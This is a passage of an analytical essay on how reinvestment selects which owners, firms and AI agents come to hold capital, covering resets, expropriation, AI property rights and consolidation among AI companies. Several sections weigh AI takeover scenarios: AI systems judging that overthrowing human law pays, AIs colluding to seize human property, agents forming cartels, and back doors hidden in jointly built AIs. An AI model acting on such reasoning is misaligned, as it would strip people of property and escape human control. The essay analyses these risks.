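dx/dt = x(1 − x)·r·Δs + τ(p − x)

In the example, heavy reinvestors put back 90% of their income and everyone else 70%, so at a 10% return r·Δs is 2% a year. If 1% of people reinvest heavily, a 2% tax stops their share of wealth at 10%, whereas without the tax it would approach 100%. At a 100% return, the same tax would let their share reach 90%.

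Losses that fall on the heavy reinvestors alone work directly against their advantage. If they lose an extra fraction h of their capital each year, the logarithm of their odds, x/(1 − x), rises each year by

r·Δs − h

and selection stops when h reaches r·Δs. At a 10% return the limit is 2% a year, which is what they would lose on average if each of them had a one-in-fifty chance every year of losing everything. At a 100% return it is 20%, or a one-in-five chance.

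When the extra loss is below the limit, its effect depends on where the lost capital goes. With a 10% return and an extra loss of 1% a year, selection is half as fast if the capital disappears, so the group needs 460 years instead of 230. If the government gives the capital to owners who reinvest less, the group's share never rises above half, just as when 1% of its capital drifts to a lower reinvestment rate each year.

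Governments seldom know how much anyone reinvests, but they can see who is large. Suppose the group of heavy reinvestors has an extra yearly loss equal to a tenth of its share, so that with 30% of all capital it loses 3% of what it has. At a 10% return, the group's growth advantage is 2% a year, so its share stops growing at 20%. At a 100% return, the advantage is 20% a year and the loss can't exceed 10%, so its share keeps growing. A levy on size would also miss a group made up of thousands of small heavy reinvestors.

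### Resets

Some upheavals redistribute everything. Let h now be the yearly chance of an event that divides all capital equally among people. The chance that a process lasting T years escapes such an event is

e^(−hT)

| Yearly chance of a reset | Chance of 230 years without one (10% return) | Chance of 23 years without one (100% return) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 89% |
| 1% | 10% | 79% |
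| 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | practically zero | 10% |

A reset doesn't end selection, because the heavy reinvestors start again from 1%. If resets occur at a rate of h per year, the average wait for an unbroken run of T years is (e^(hT) − 1)/h. At 1% per year, the wait is about 900 years for a run of 230 years and 26 years for a run of 23.

The fast economy looks much safer here only if upheavals are no more frequent in it than in the slow one. An economy that doubles every nine months could overturn the balance of power between countries in a few years, and governments that foresee this may act before it happens. If the yearly chance of a reset rose in proportion to the return, from 1% to 10%, the fast economy would have the same 10% chance as the slow one of avoiding a reset for as long as selection takes.

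Concentration may also provoke a reset. Suppose the yearly chance is k times the group's share. The chance that the group gets from a share x₀ to a share x₁ without a reset is then

((1 − x₁)/(1 − x₀))^(k/(r·Δs))

If k is 2%, the chance of a reset is 1% a year when the group owns half of everything. In the slow economy, where the return is 10%, the group has a 51% chance of growing from 1% to half, but only a 1% chance of reaching 99%. At a 100% return, those chances are 93% and 63%.

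### How often owners have lost everything

In 1626 Peter Minuit paid about $24 for Manhattan. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, calculates that this would have grown to about $1.6 billion by 1995 at 5% a year, but to only $1.3 million at 3%. At a 10% return, the heavy reinvestors have the same two-point advantage, which over 369 years would make them more than a thousand times richer than a rival who started with the same amount. But they would have to keep their property for all that time, and England took the colony from the Dutch 38 years after the purchase.

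The digest summarises an early version of Jorion and Goetzmann's *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), which collected share-price indices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. American shares rose fastest, at 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, 100 invested in American shares grew to more than 2,300, and 100 in the median market to about 180. These figures leave out dividends, so they understate the returns of owners in every country who reinvested them. But part of the gap comes from wars, expropriations and political upheavals, which no payout policy can undo.

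Leaving out failed markets makes the record look better than it was. In the early version, an index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year. An index that also included failed markets, and assumed that they lost half their value when they closed, rose by 4.74%. That difference of 0.6 points a year is enough to make the first index more than 50% higher by the end. Markets that later vanished fell by 27% in the year before they closed, which gave owners some warning, but markets that closed and then recovered also fell, by 16%.

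The published version of Jorion and Goetzmann's paper assumed a 75% loss when a market closed for good. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think this is still too low and put the loss at 100%. Shareholders in Russia after 1917 and China after 1949 lost all their rights, and Shanghai's stock exchange did not reopen until 1990. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets* adds that investors in Eastern Europe got no compensation either, and that the threat of nationalisation can hold returns down for decades. Such a threat slows selection even if nothing is seized, because it lowers r.

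Białkowski and Ronn also count Germany after 1933, Austria after 1938 and France after 1940 as total losses, although shareholders in all three countries could trade again later. They argue that once a regime can strip some people of their property arbitrarily, nobody's property is secure. For selection, these cases are closer to an aimed loss than to a reset, because the Nazi state took the property of Jewish owners while many others kept theirs. Shares of wealth therefore shifted for reasons unrelated to reinvestment.

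Wealth has made people targets for confiscation before. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which concentrated on the wealthiest merchants of Jewish descent. Its victims had to surrender all their assets, and the Inquisition used the money to look for more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover a loan from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. So a successful merchant was more likely to lose everything and also found it harder to borrow.

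By Piketty's figures, the richest 1% in France owned roughly 60% of all wealth in 1910 and a little over 20% in 1970, after two world wars, inflation, nationalisations and heavy taxes. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's fell by a factor of about six. If they had been the heavy reinvestors of the example, they would have needed about 90 years to regain their earlier ratio at a 10% return, or nine years at 100%.

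The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass-mobilisation wars, violent revolutions, state collapse and deadly plagues have ever reduced inequality substantially. At least two of these would probably reduce it less after full automation. Plagues reduced inequality by making workers scarce, which raised wages, and that can't happen in an economy that doesn't need workers. Mass mobilisation made governments tax the rich to pay for huge armies and keep the public willing to fight, and a government with robot soldiers might not need to do either. Revolutions may also become rarer, as Trammell and Patel suggest, since a ruler with a robot army doesn't depend on soldiers who might change sides.

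Any estimate of h is mostly guesswork. If ten of the 39 markets had failed permanently over 75 years, the rate would be about 0.34% a year, and a country would have a 46% chance of surviving 230 years. But this is the risk to owners whose capital is all in one country. Someone who had spread their capital evenly across all 39 markets would have lost under 3% of it when any one of them failed. Trammell and Patel similarly advise ambitious investors to prefer capital that can move, in case a shock or a tax hits the country where it is held. Over centuries, selection would therefore favour owners who diversify across countries as well as those who save.

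Lenders face a different risk, which is default. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in *This Time Is Different* (2009), counted at least 250 government defaults on foreign debt between 1800 and 2009. A default takes money from bondholders but usually leaves factories intact, so an AI agent that kept its savings in government bonds would become poorer relative to one that owned factories.

Property could be more secure in the future than it was in the past. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that people have learned over the last few centuries to coordinate on larger scales, which has greatly reduced war and theft. Hanson concludes that modest savings now could support many descendants later, as long as property stays secure. If the yearly risk of a reset has fallen to 0.1%, heavy reinvestors would have a good chance even in the slow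 economy. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, too short a time to distinguish a 0.1% yearly risk from a 1% one.

### What an AI agent can own

Unlike the people, families and companies discussed so far, an AI agent can't legally own anything. Salib and Goldstein write that AI systems are currently the property of the companies that create them and can't make enforceable contracts. An owner may take whatever an agent earns, forbid it to trade, reprogram it or delete it. If the owner promises the agent a share of the proceeds, the owner can break the promise without penalty.

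An agent can still control capital that legally belongs to someone else. Companies are the most familiar case. Courts protect a company's capital from outsiders, but its shareholders can replace the agent whenever they like. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. Limited liability companies have looser rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could write an operating agreement that binds such a company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

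In a trust, a person or company called the trustee owns the assets and must follow the trust deed. The deed could require the trustee to reinvest 90% of income and to let an AI agent choose the investments. This would protect the reinvestment rule more than the agent, since the trustee could normally change the model and keep the rule.

A cryptocurrency wallet is the closest thing to property that an agent could hold by itself. Anyone who knows the wallet's private key can spend the money without approval from a bank or registrar. But the agent runs on a computer that someone else controls, and that person can copy the key or switch the machine off. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can also freeze them.

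These limits don't matter for an AI-run company, which can compound for a century without the AI owning anything, as long as the shareholders want it to. They do matter when an agent's own payout rule is supposed to persist, because people can lawfully take all the agent's capital at any time, and so control it as breeders control their animals.

Governments can also stop an AI system from working without taking or freezing anyone's money. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all its customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the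 controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

No property changed hands, but a business that ran entirely on one of the two models would have lost about 19 days of income, or 5% of a year's. If it earned 10% on its capital and reinvested 90% of that, it would have grown by about 8.5% that year instead of 9%. It would have lost a quarter of its lead over a rival that reinvested 70% and used a different model. A business that could switch models within a day would have lost almost nothing. This risk therefore falls on firms that depend on one model, however much they reinvest.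 The model's developer could cause the same loss by withdrawing it.

### Property rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They mean AI that is at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans. They want to prevent a war between people and AI, and they accept that AI would accumulate wealth as a side effect.

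In their model, people and an AI with different goals each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small agreement, such as one to swap a vaccine for some computing time. Every such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than 5,000, and trading peacefully is better than attacking.

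Salib and Goldstein say that valuing the future less than the present would only mean that more deals are necessary. This is true only if the chance that the arrangement collapses before each new deal is no more than 0.06%. Above that, the expected total never reaches 5,000, however long the trading goes on. The limit works out to a yearly chance of collapse of about 20% with one deal a day, but only 0.7% with one deal a month. Bigger or more frequent deals would allow a higher yearly chance, and a fast-growing economy should have both.

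The proposal would remove the main obstacle to selection on AI agents' reinvestment today. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same rights on economic grounds, and says that AI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. If that is right, these rights would both protect capital and raise its return, and both effects would speed up selection.

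Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems reproduce freely, improve themselves without oversight, keep their affairs private, or invest in weapons or political influence. These restrictions don't limit how much capital an AI can build up, since its capital can grow without the AI copying itself. They do warn that a moderately powerful AI could use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needs to cooperate. Selection makes that danger somewhat worse, because the AI systems that get rich soonest will tend to be the ones that spend least on anything except growth. But courts can fine an AI that owns property, and because a fine falls on a particular system, a regulator could use fines to hold back the systems that worried it most.

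In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi points out that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would recover their training costs only from systems that wanted to pay them back. Developers would then have a commercial reason to build AI that shares their goals. Selection would work against this over time. Suppose one group of AI systems sends 30% of its income to its developers forever, another sends 10%, and both reinvest the rest. Their reinvestment rates would be 70% and 90%, as in the earlier example, so the second group would go from 1% of all capital to half in 230 years at a 10% return, or 23 years at 100%. A fixed debt for training costs, which an AI could pay off, would avoid this.

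Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on people having something to sell. They expect this to last longer than most people think, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI whose computing time is extremely valuable might likewise pay people to look after its servers. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this fails if the AI runs short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. Energy may also eventually limit a fast-growing economy, so human labour could lose its value to AI owners just as selection was starting to have an effect. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and remove the shortage, which could work on Earth until waste heat became the limit.

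They also doubt that governments would tax AI owners into poverty. Foreign companies can't vote, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that trade stops being worthwhile. But the Inquisition ruined merchants for generations despite their usefulness, at great cost to Portugal.

### Whether property would survive advanced AI

Trammell and Patel's claim about inequality is conditional. The shocks that used to interrupt accumulation could disappear if AI locks in a more stable world or lets people control the wealth they leave behind. Trammell and Patel expect governments to struggle to tax capital mainly because it can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, they can have twice as much there as in the first within about a decade at a 5% return, and within a year at 100%. A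 country that attracted capital this way might soon outgrow all the others and be too strong for them to punish. Trammell and Patel still think a global tax on capital is worth trying for, and hope AI might help governments monitor one another.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply published within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises as "basic math", but lists several premises they leave unstated. One is that everyone will keep respecting private property at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Mowshowitz thinks a democracy that still controlled its capital would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. If democracy failed, whoever had taken control would decide what happened to property, and he expects that to be AI by default. Even if property rights held, he argues, AI systems that could own capital would earn the best returns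 and end up with nearly all of it. At some point they might agree to take what people had left while respecting one another's holdings, as has happened to other groups that had wealth but no power.

Mowshowitz's reply is a strong objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast about families and heirs, but a weaker one to the claim about selection, which doesn't depend on whether the owners are human.

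Hanson's 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* gives the best-known argument that AI would leave human property alone. It compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants neighbours who obey the law. Hanson thinks that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people could live comfortably on their savings, however strange the robots' aims were.

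In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why powerful majorities mostly don't rob weak minorities. Short people could kill all the tall people, but then blond people might be next. Attacks are hard to coordinate, the victims have friends and business partners everywhere, and each success makes the next attack easier, which frightens everyone. This is why the younger majority doesn't rob pensioners, although it could.

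Hanson adds that the victims would have to be a large enough group for the attack to be worthwhile. That part of his argument weakens as wealth concentrates. If 1% of owners held 90% of all capital, dividing everything equally would make the other 99% nearly ten times richer. Selection on reinvestment concentrates wealth, so it steadily raises the reward for confiscation. The rising hazard in the formulas above is one way to represent this.

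Assadi also thinks that AI systems would hesitate to break property rules they relied on themselves. Secure property is, in Assadi's view, a focal point, a rule that everyone keeps because they expect everyone else to keep it. The other 49 American states could seize Alaskans' property, worth roughly $1 trillion, but doing so would destroy trust in everyone's property. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed and Lenin retreated from these policies.

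Assadi names three ways this could fail. One AI might become so powerful that it needs nobody else, a group of AI systems might coordinate well enough to do without property rules, or AI systems might settle on a rule that protects only AI. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which would make the first outcome much more likely, at 5–10%, arguing that computing power and data couldn't grow quickly enough to keep up. The evidence on accelerating research that Chan and colleagues collected makes this estimate look rather low.

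Assadi's historical cases suggest that the speed of change matters more than inequality of power. Amazon is far better organised than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock, because they share a legal system. Assadi's clearest case of total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a much more powerful society arrived suddenly and shared no institutions with the people it destroyed. Gradual change would give AI systems time to become customers, suppliers and shareholders inside human law.

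*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this reasoning. It argues that AI systems could betray people without alarming one another, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen expects the farmer to rob the neighbours. AI systems might also be able to establish trust in ways people cannot, by inspecting each other's minds for honesty or by building a new AI together that they both trusted. The page imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. No one can predict when the humans would take over, but few people would expect the arrangement to last.

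In the bargaining model that Salib and Goldstein use, each side compares a peaceful split with what it could expect from war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72%. It would then gain by overthrowing a legal system under which people owned most things, unless the gains from continued trade made up the difference. Rights that let AI systems build up wealth gradually would bring ownership closer to the balance of power, so they might make property more stable while leaving people with less and less of it.

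The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI systems could trust one another without a general rule against theft. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one side could hide a back door in an AI built jointly to enforce a treaty. This fits how agents behaved in Andon Labs' simulated markets, where they formed cartels and then undercut them. But those agents could not inspect one another, and later ones might be able to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether majorities leave minorities alone for reasons that would apply to any agents, or because of human empathy and conformity. If the reasons are human, the fact that a law has protected pensioners for centuries is little evidence of what AI would do.

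Selection among AI owners could continue even if humans lost all their property. Suppose AI systems held 10% of the world's capital, seized the rest and divided it in proportion to what each already had. Their relative shares would stay the same, and those that reinvested most would keep gaining share. If the strongest systems instead took whatever they could, military strength would decide who owned what, and past reinvestment would help a system only if it had paid for weapons.

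## Mergers and the shrinking number of competitors

Capital can also move from one reinvestment policy to another by agreement, when firms merge. The merged firm then has to decide what fraction of its income to reinvest. That decision can change the economy's average reinvestment rate as much in a day as selection would in decades.

### What happens to the two policies

Let two firms hold the shares x₁ and x₂ of all capital and reinvest the fractions s₁ and s₂ of their income. The merged firm might settle on the weighted average of the two rates,

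(x₁·s₁ + x₂·s₂)/(x₁ + x₂)

The average across all capital then stays where it was, but the variance falls by

x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂) × (s₁ − s₂)²

This slows selection, whose speed depends on the variance. In the earlier example, three equal firms reinvest 50%, 70% and 90% and earn 20%. If the first and third merge and the combined firm reinvests 70%, the formula gives a loss of 1/6 × 0.16, or 0.0267, which is the whole variance. Selection then stops because both remaining firms reinvest at the same rate.

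A buyer may instead apply its own policy to everything it buys. If firm 1 buys firm 2, the average moves by

x₂·(s₁ − s₂)

When the 90% firm buys the 50% firm, the average rises by 13.3 points, an increase that would have taken selection alone 31 years. If the 50% firm buys the 90% firm instead, the average drops by the same amount, and selection can never raise it above 70%, because no firm with the 90% policy is left.

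| Merger among the three firms | Average reinvestment rate afterwards | Variance | Points selection then adds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 0.0267 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 90% firms merge and average their rates | 70.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% firm buys 50% firm and imposes its rate | 83.3% | 0.0089 | 0.18 |
| 50% firm buys 90% firm and imposes its rate | 56.7% | 0.0089 | 0.18 |
| 90% firm buys 70% firm and imposes its rate | 76.7% | 0.0356 | 0.71 |

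The last merger speeds selection up, because it removes the firm in the middle and leaves the two extremes.

When mergers combine firms without regard to strategy, takeovers preserve much more of the variation that selection needs than compromises do. If twelve equal firms merge into four, each made of three, and every merged firm averages its members' reinvestment rates, about 27% of the variance in rates survives on average. If each merged firm instead adopts the rate of one member chosen at random, about 82% survives.

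Whether mergers help or hinder heavy reinvestment depends on which firms do the buying. A firm that retains its income has cash for acquisitions, but a large idle reserve also makes it an attractive target, as in Dutta and Radner's theory. A firm with highly priced shares can pay with those shares, regardless of how much income it has retained.

The largest potential buyers of AI companies look like heavy reinvestors. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $376.1 billion on capital in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, citing company filings. These are totals rather than shares of earnings, so they indicate reinvestment rates only roughly, but a start-up bought by one of the four in 2026 would probably not have come under a policy of paying out more to shareholders.

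### How long firms last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. In Alchian's and Friedman's accounts of selection, loss-making firms disappear, but mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths in this sample and bankruptcy only 4.5%.

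Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years, with estimates from seven to twelve years depending on the method. The risk hardly changed with age, so a company that had reported sales for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had reported them for ten. Estimates of that risk range from 5.8% to 9.9% a year. If acquisitions consistently accounted for 45% of disappearances, a company had a 2.6% to 4.5% chance of being acquired each year.

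Large companies last longer. Grobys (2022) reports in *On Survivor Stocks in the S&P 500 Stock Index* that 86 of the 500 companies in the index in March 1957 were still members fifty years later. Grobys also describes a study by Jeremy Siegel and Jeremy Schwartz, who found that 125 of the 500 had remained intact until the end of 2003, including those that had changed their names. In Britain, 53 of the companies in the first FTSE 100 index of 1984 were missing from it by 2021, according to *On the Mortality of Companies*. The table converts these figures into yearly rates. It also gives the chance that a company lasts long enough for a group that reinvests 90%, while everyone else reinvests 70%, to grow from 1% to half of all capital.

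| Companies | Rate of exit per year | Chance of lasting 23 years (100% return) | Chance of lasting 230 years (10% return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American listed companies, lowest estimate | 5.8% | 26% | 0.0002% |
| S&P 500 of 1957, still in the index in 2007 | 3.5% | 45% | 0.03% |
| S&P 500 of 1957, intact in 2003 | 3.0% | 51% | 0.1% |
| FTSE 100 of 1984, still in the index in 2021 | 2.0% | 63% | 0.9% |

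A firm can leave an index without disappearing, so the second and fourth rows exaggerate the risk. Even so, hardly any firm would last through selection at a 10% return. Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578 and supposedly the oldest in the world, which went into liquidation in 2006 when another company bought its assets.

At an exit rate of 5.8% a year, a company lasts 17 years on average, or about 17 rounds of competition if each year's decision about profits counts as one round. At a 10% return, a firm that reinvests 90% of its profits will be about 41% larger after 17 rounds than a rival that started at the same size and reinvests 70%. If luck varies as much as it did among the French manufacturers, the firm that reinvests more will be the larger of the two only about 62% of the time. At a 100% return, the same 17 rounds make it about 31 times as large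 as its rival. In a fast economy, selection can therefore sort individual firms by reinvestment policy within their lifetimes, as long as takeovers don't also speed up.

Owners' capital often outlives the firm. Siegel and Schwartz compared three portfolios based on the original S&P 500. The first held only the 125 intact companies, the second added shares in companies that had bought original members, and the third also added every spin-off. Average returns hardly differed. An owner who reinvests 90% of everything received can thus keep doing so through any number of mergers, while a payout rule in a company's charter may end with the company.

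Grobys also found that the shares of the long-lived companies behaved like those of profitable firms that invest conservatively. This is weak evidence, since the list includes only companies already known to have survived, but it does not suggest that the companies that lasted were the ones that expanded most aggressively.

### Consolidation among AI companies

Several AI companies merged outright in 2025 and 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The SpaceX deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (Tesla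 North, 2026, *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand*).

These values can illustrate the merger formula if market value approximates capital. xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's value. If xAI had reinvested 30 percentage points more of its income than SpaceX, and the merged company followed SpaceX's rule, the average reinvestment rate across their joint capital would have fallen by 6 percentage points.

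Smaller developers are merging to keep up. The Canadian company Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement on 16 September 2026, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Cohere (2026) describes both as suppliers of secure AI to governments and heavily regulated industries. They hope to rival OpenAI and Anthropic and still need regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). A merger like this leaves one fewer firm, but it may preserve more variety in the long run than if both failed.

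Suppliers are consolidating too. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that the chipmaker Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes optical networking equipment, for $115 billion in shares. Because Marvell used its own shares, as xAI did when it bought X, what it could buy depended more on its share price than on the profit it had kept.

Some deals have much of the effect of a takeover but leave the company in existence. In December 2025 Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, licensed its technology to Nvidia in a deal reported at US$20 billion (w.media, *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal*, 2026). Groq's founder, president and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq carried on as an independent company under a new chief executive. Its board still decides what to do with its income, but Nvidia now employs the people and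 can use the technology that would have earned much of that income. Statistics on company deaths, like those of Daepp and colleagues, would miss this kind of consolidation because Groq still exists.

Competitors also own parts of one another. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A group of suppliers that includes Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google agreed to buy another $26 billion of nonvoting stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models while selling AI of their own.

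These part-owners can't impose a payout policy. Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic's reinvestment rate therefore remains a separate strategy from theirs. But the stakes limit how far selection can reduce their owners' share of wealth. If a firm holds 15% of a rival that outgrows it without limit, and neither the firm nor its owners sell, those owners will still hold at least 15% of the combined wealth in the long run, however poor the firm's own policy was.

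Common ownership doesn't guarantee a merger. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, and Tesla had put $2 billion into xAI. Committees of independent directors conducted the merger talks, and Musk could not take part. According to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*, Tesla's shareholders would probably have wanted a premium of 20% or more, and the merger would have needed votes from over half of all Tesla shares and approval from regulators in the European Union and China. On 7 December 2026 the companies ended the talks because they could not agree on price and other terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, cautions that ending the talks may be a step in the negotiation, given that Musk controls both companies.

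### One holder left

If consolidation left one firm owning all capital, the covariance between reinvestment and growth would be zero because there would be no other firms to compare. Only the transmission term of the Price equation could still change the average reinvestment rate. The remaining firm need not be a heavy reinvestor. It might have bought its competitors with highly valued shares or gained a technological lead from a fast takeoff. It could also pay out more without falling behind, because it would have no competitors.

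Several firms could reach the same result by agreeing on a reinvestment rate, but any member that broke the agreement would gain. If the agreed rate is 70% and one member secretly reinvests 90%, it doubles in size relative to the others in about 35 years at a 10% return, or three and a half years at 100%. The others would have plenty of time to notice in a slow economy but much less in a fast one.

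The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international institutions.

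Bostrom argues that a singleton could avoid harmful evolution by deliberately changing which traits bring success. It could also prevent the race to colonise space that Robin Hanson's model predicts would otherwise use up resources everyone might have used. Such a race would be the most extreme form of selection on reinvestment. The disadvantage of a singleton is that nobody could overtake it if it stagnated, whereas other states can overtake a badly run country.

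A singleton might also form without conquest. Bostrom suggests that all advanced agents might come to hold the same values, or that a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another. A code that limited reinvestment would have to make exclusion cost a firm more than it gains by cheating. In the example above, cheating earns the firm 2% growth a year at a 10% return and 20% at a 100% return.

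AI agents might go further and merge their goals by agreement. Two agents could hand their capital to a new one that maximises a weighted sum of their objectives, with weights that reflect their bargaining power. They would avoid spending resources on fighting each other, and neither could outgrow the other, because neither would own anything separately.

This bargain may change little, because an efficient merger of goals has the same effect as selection. Suppose one agent discounts the future at 2% a year and the other at 4%, both value spending by its logarithm, and their goals start with equal weight. The merged agent's best plan shifts spending steadily toward the patient party's goal, which receives 73% of it after fifty years and 88% after a hundred. The log odds of that share rise by 0.02 a year, the same rate as when a patient owner bought assets from an impatient one. The two parties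 could instead agree to a fixed half-and-half split, but both would later prefer to trade away from it.

Such a merger would depend on whether each agent could check the new agent's design. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as feasible for advanced AI, while Assadi warns of hidden back doors. A firm that averages two reinvestment rates requires much less trust, because its owners can read the accounts.

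### Splits, departures and rivalry inside

Large organisations also split up. Daepp and colleagues describe a frequent "fusion–fission" among firms, which merge and split as the cost of doing things within one firm falls or rises. Founders and senior staff also leave to start new companies. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI, and Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a company called Discovery Loop with other former senior Google employees, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, so its payout policy may differ from Google's.

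Departures that create new firms restore variety, but the new firms start small. At a 10% return on capital, a new firm with 0.1% of all capital that reinvests 90% of its returns, while all others reinvest 70%, would need about 345 years to hold half of all capital. At a 100% return, it would need about 35 years. An organisation staffed mostly by copies of one AI model might also lose fewer members to new firms, unless the copies came to differ from one another.

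Control of a firm sometimes changes hands without a split. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of share, and that a trust takes over once enough of them have left. A policy that depended on the founders' views could change then, even if the company had no rivals.

Competition can also continue inside the last firm. If a head office let its divisions keep different fractions of their earnings, capital would drift to the division that kept the largest fraction, as it does among separate firms. But the head office could reverse this with one budget, so it would control selection among its divisions as a breeder does among animals.

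Bostrom stresses that a singleton, like a liberal democracy, may contain many different independent agents with their own goals. If such a singleton protected private property and taxed everyone's capital at the same rate without redistributing the revenue, selection on reinvestment could continue among its inhabitants. Interruptions would be less likely than they are now, because the singleton could prevent wars and revolutions, giving heavy reinvestors all the time they needed. The singleton could also stop selection at any time by taxing growth.
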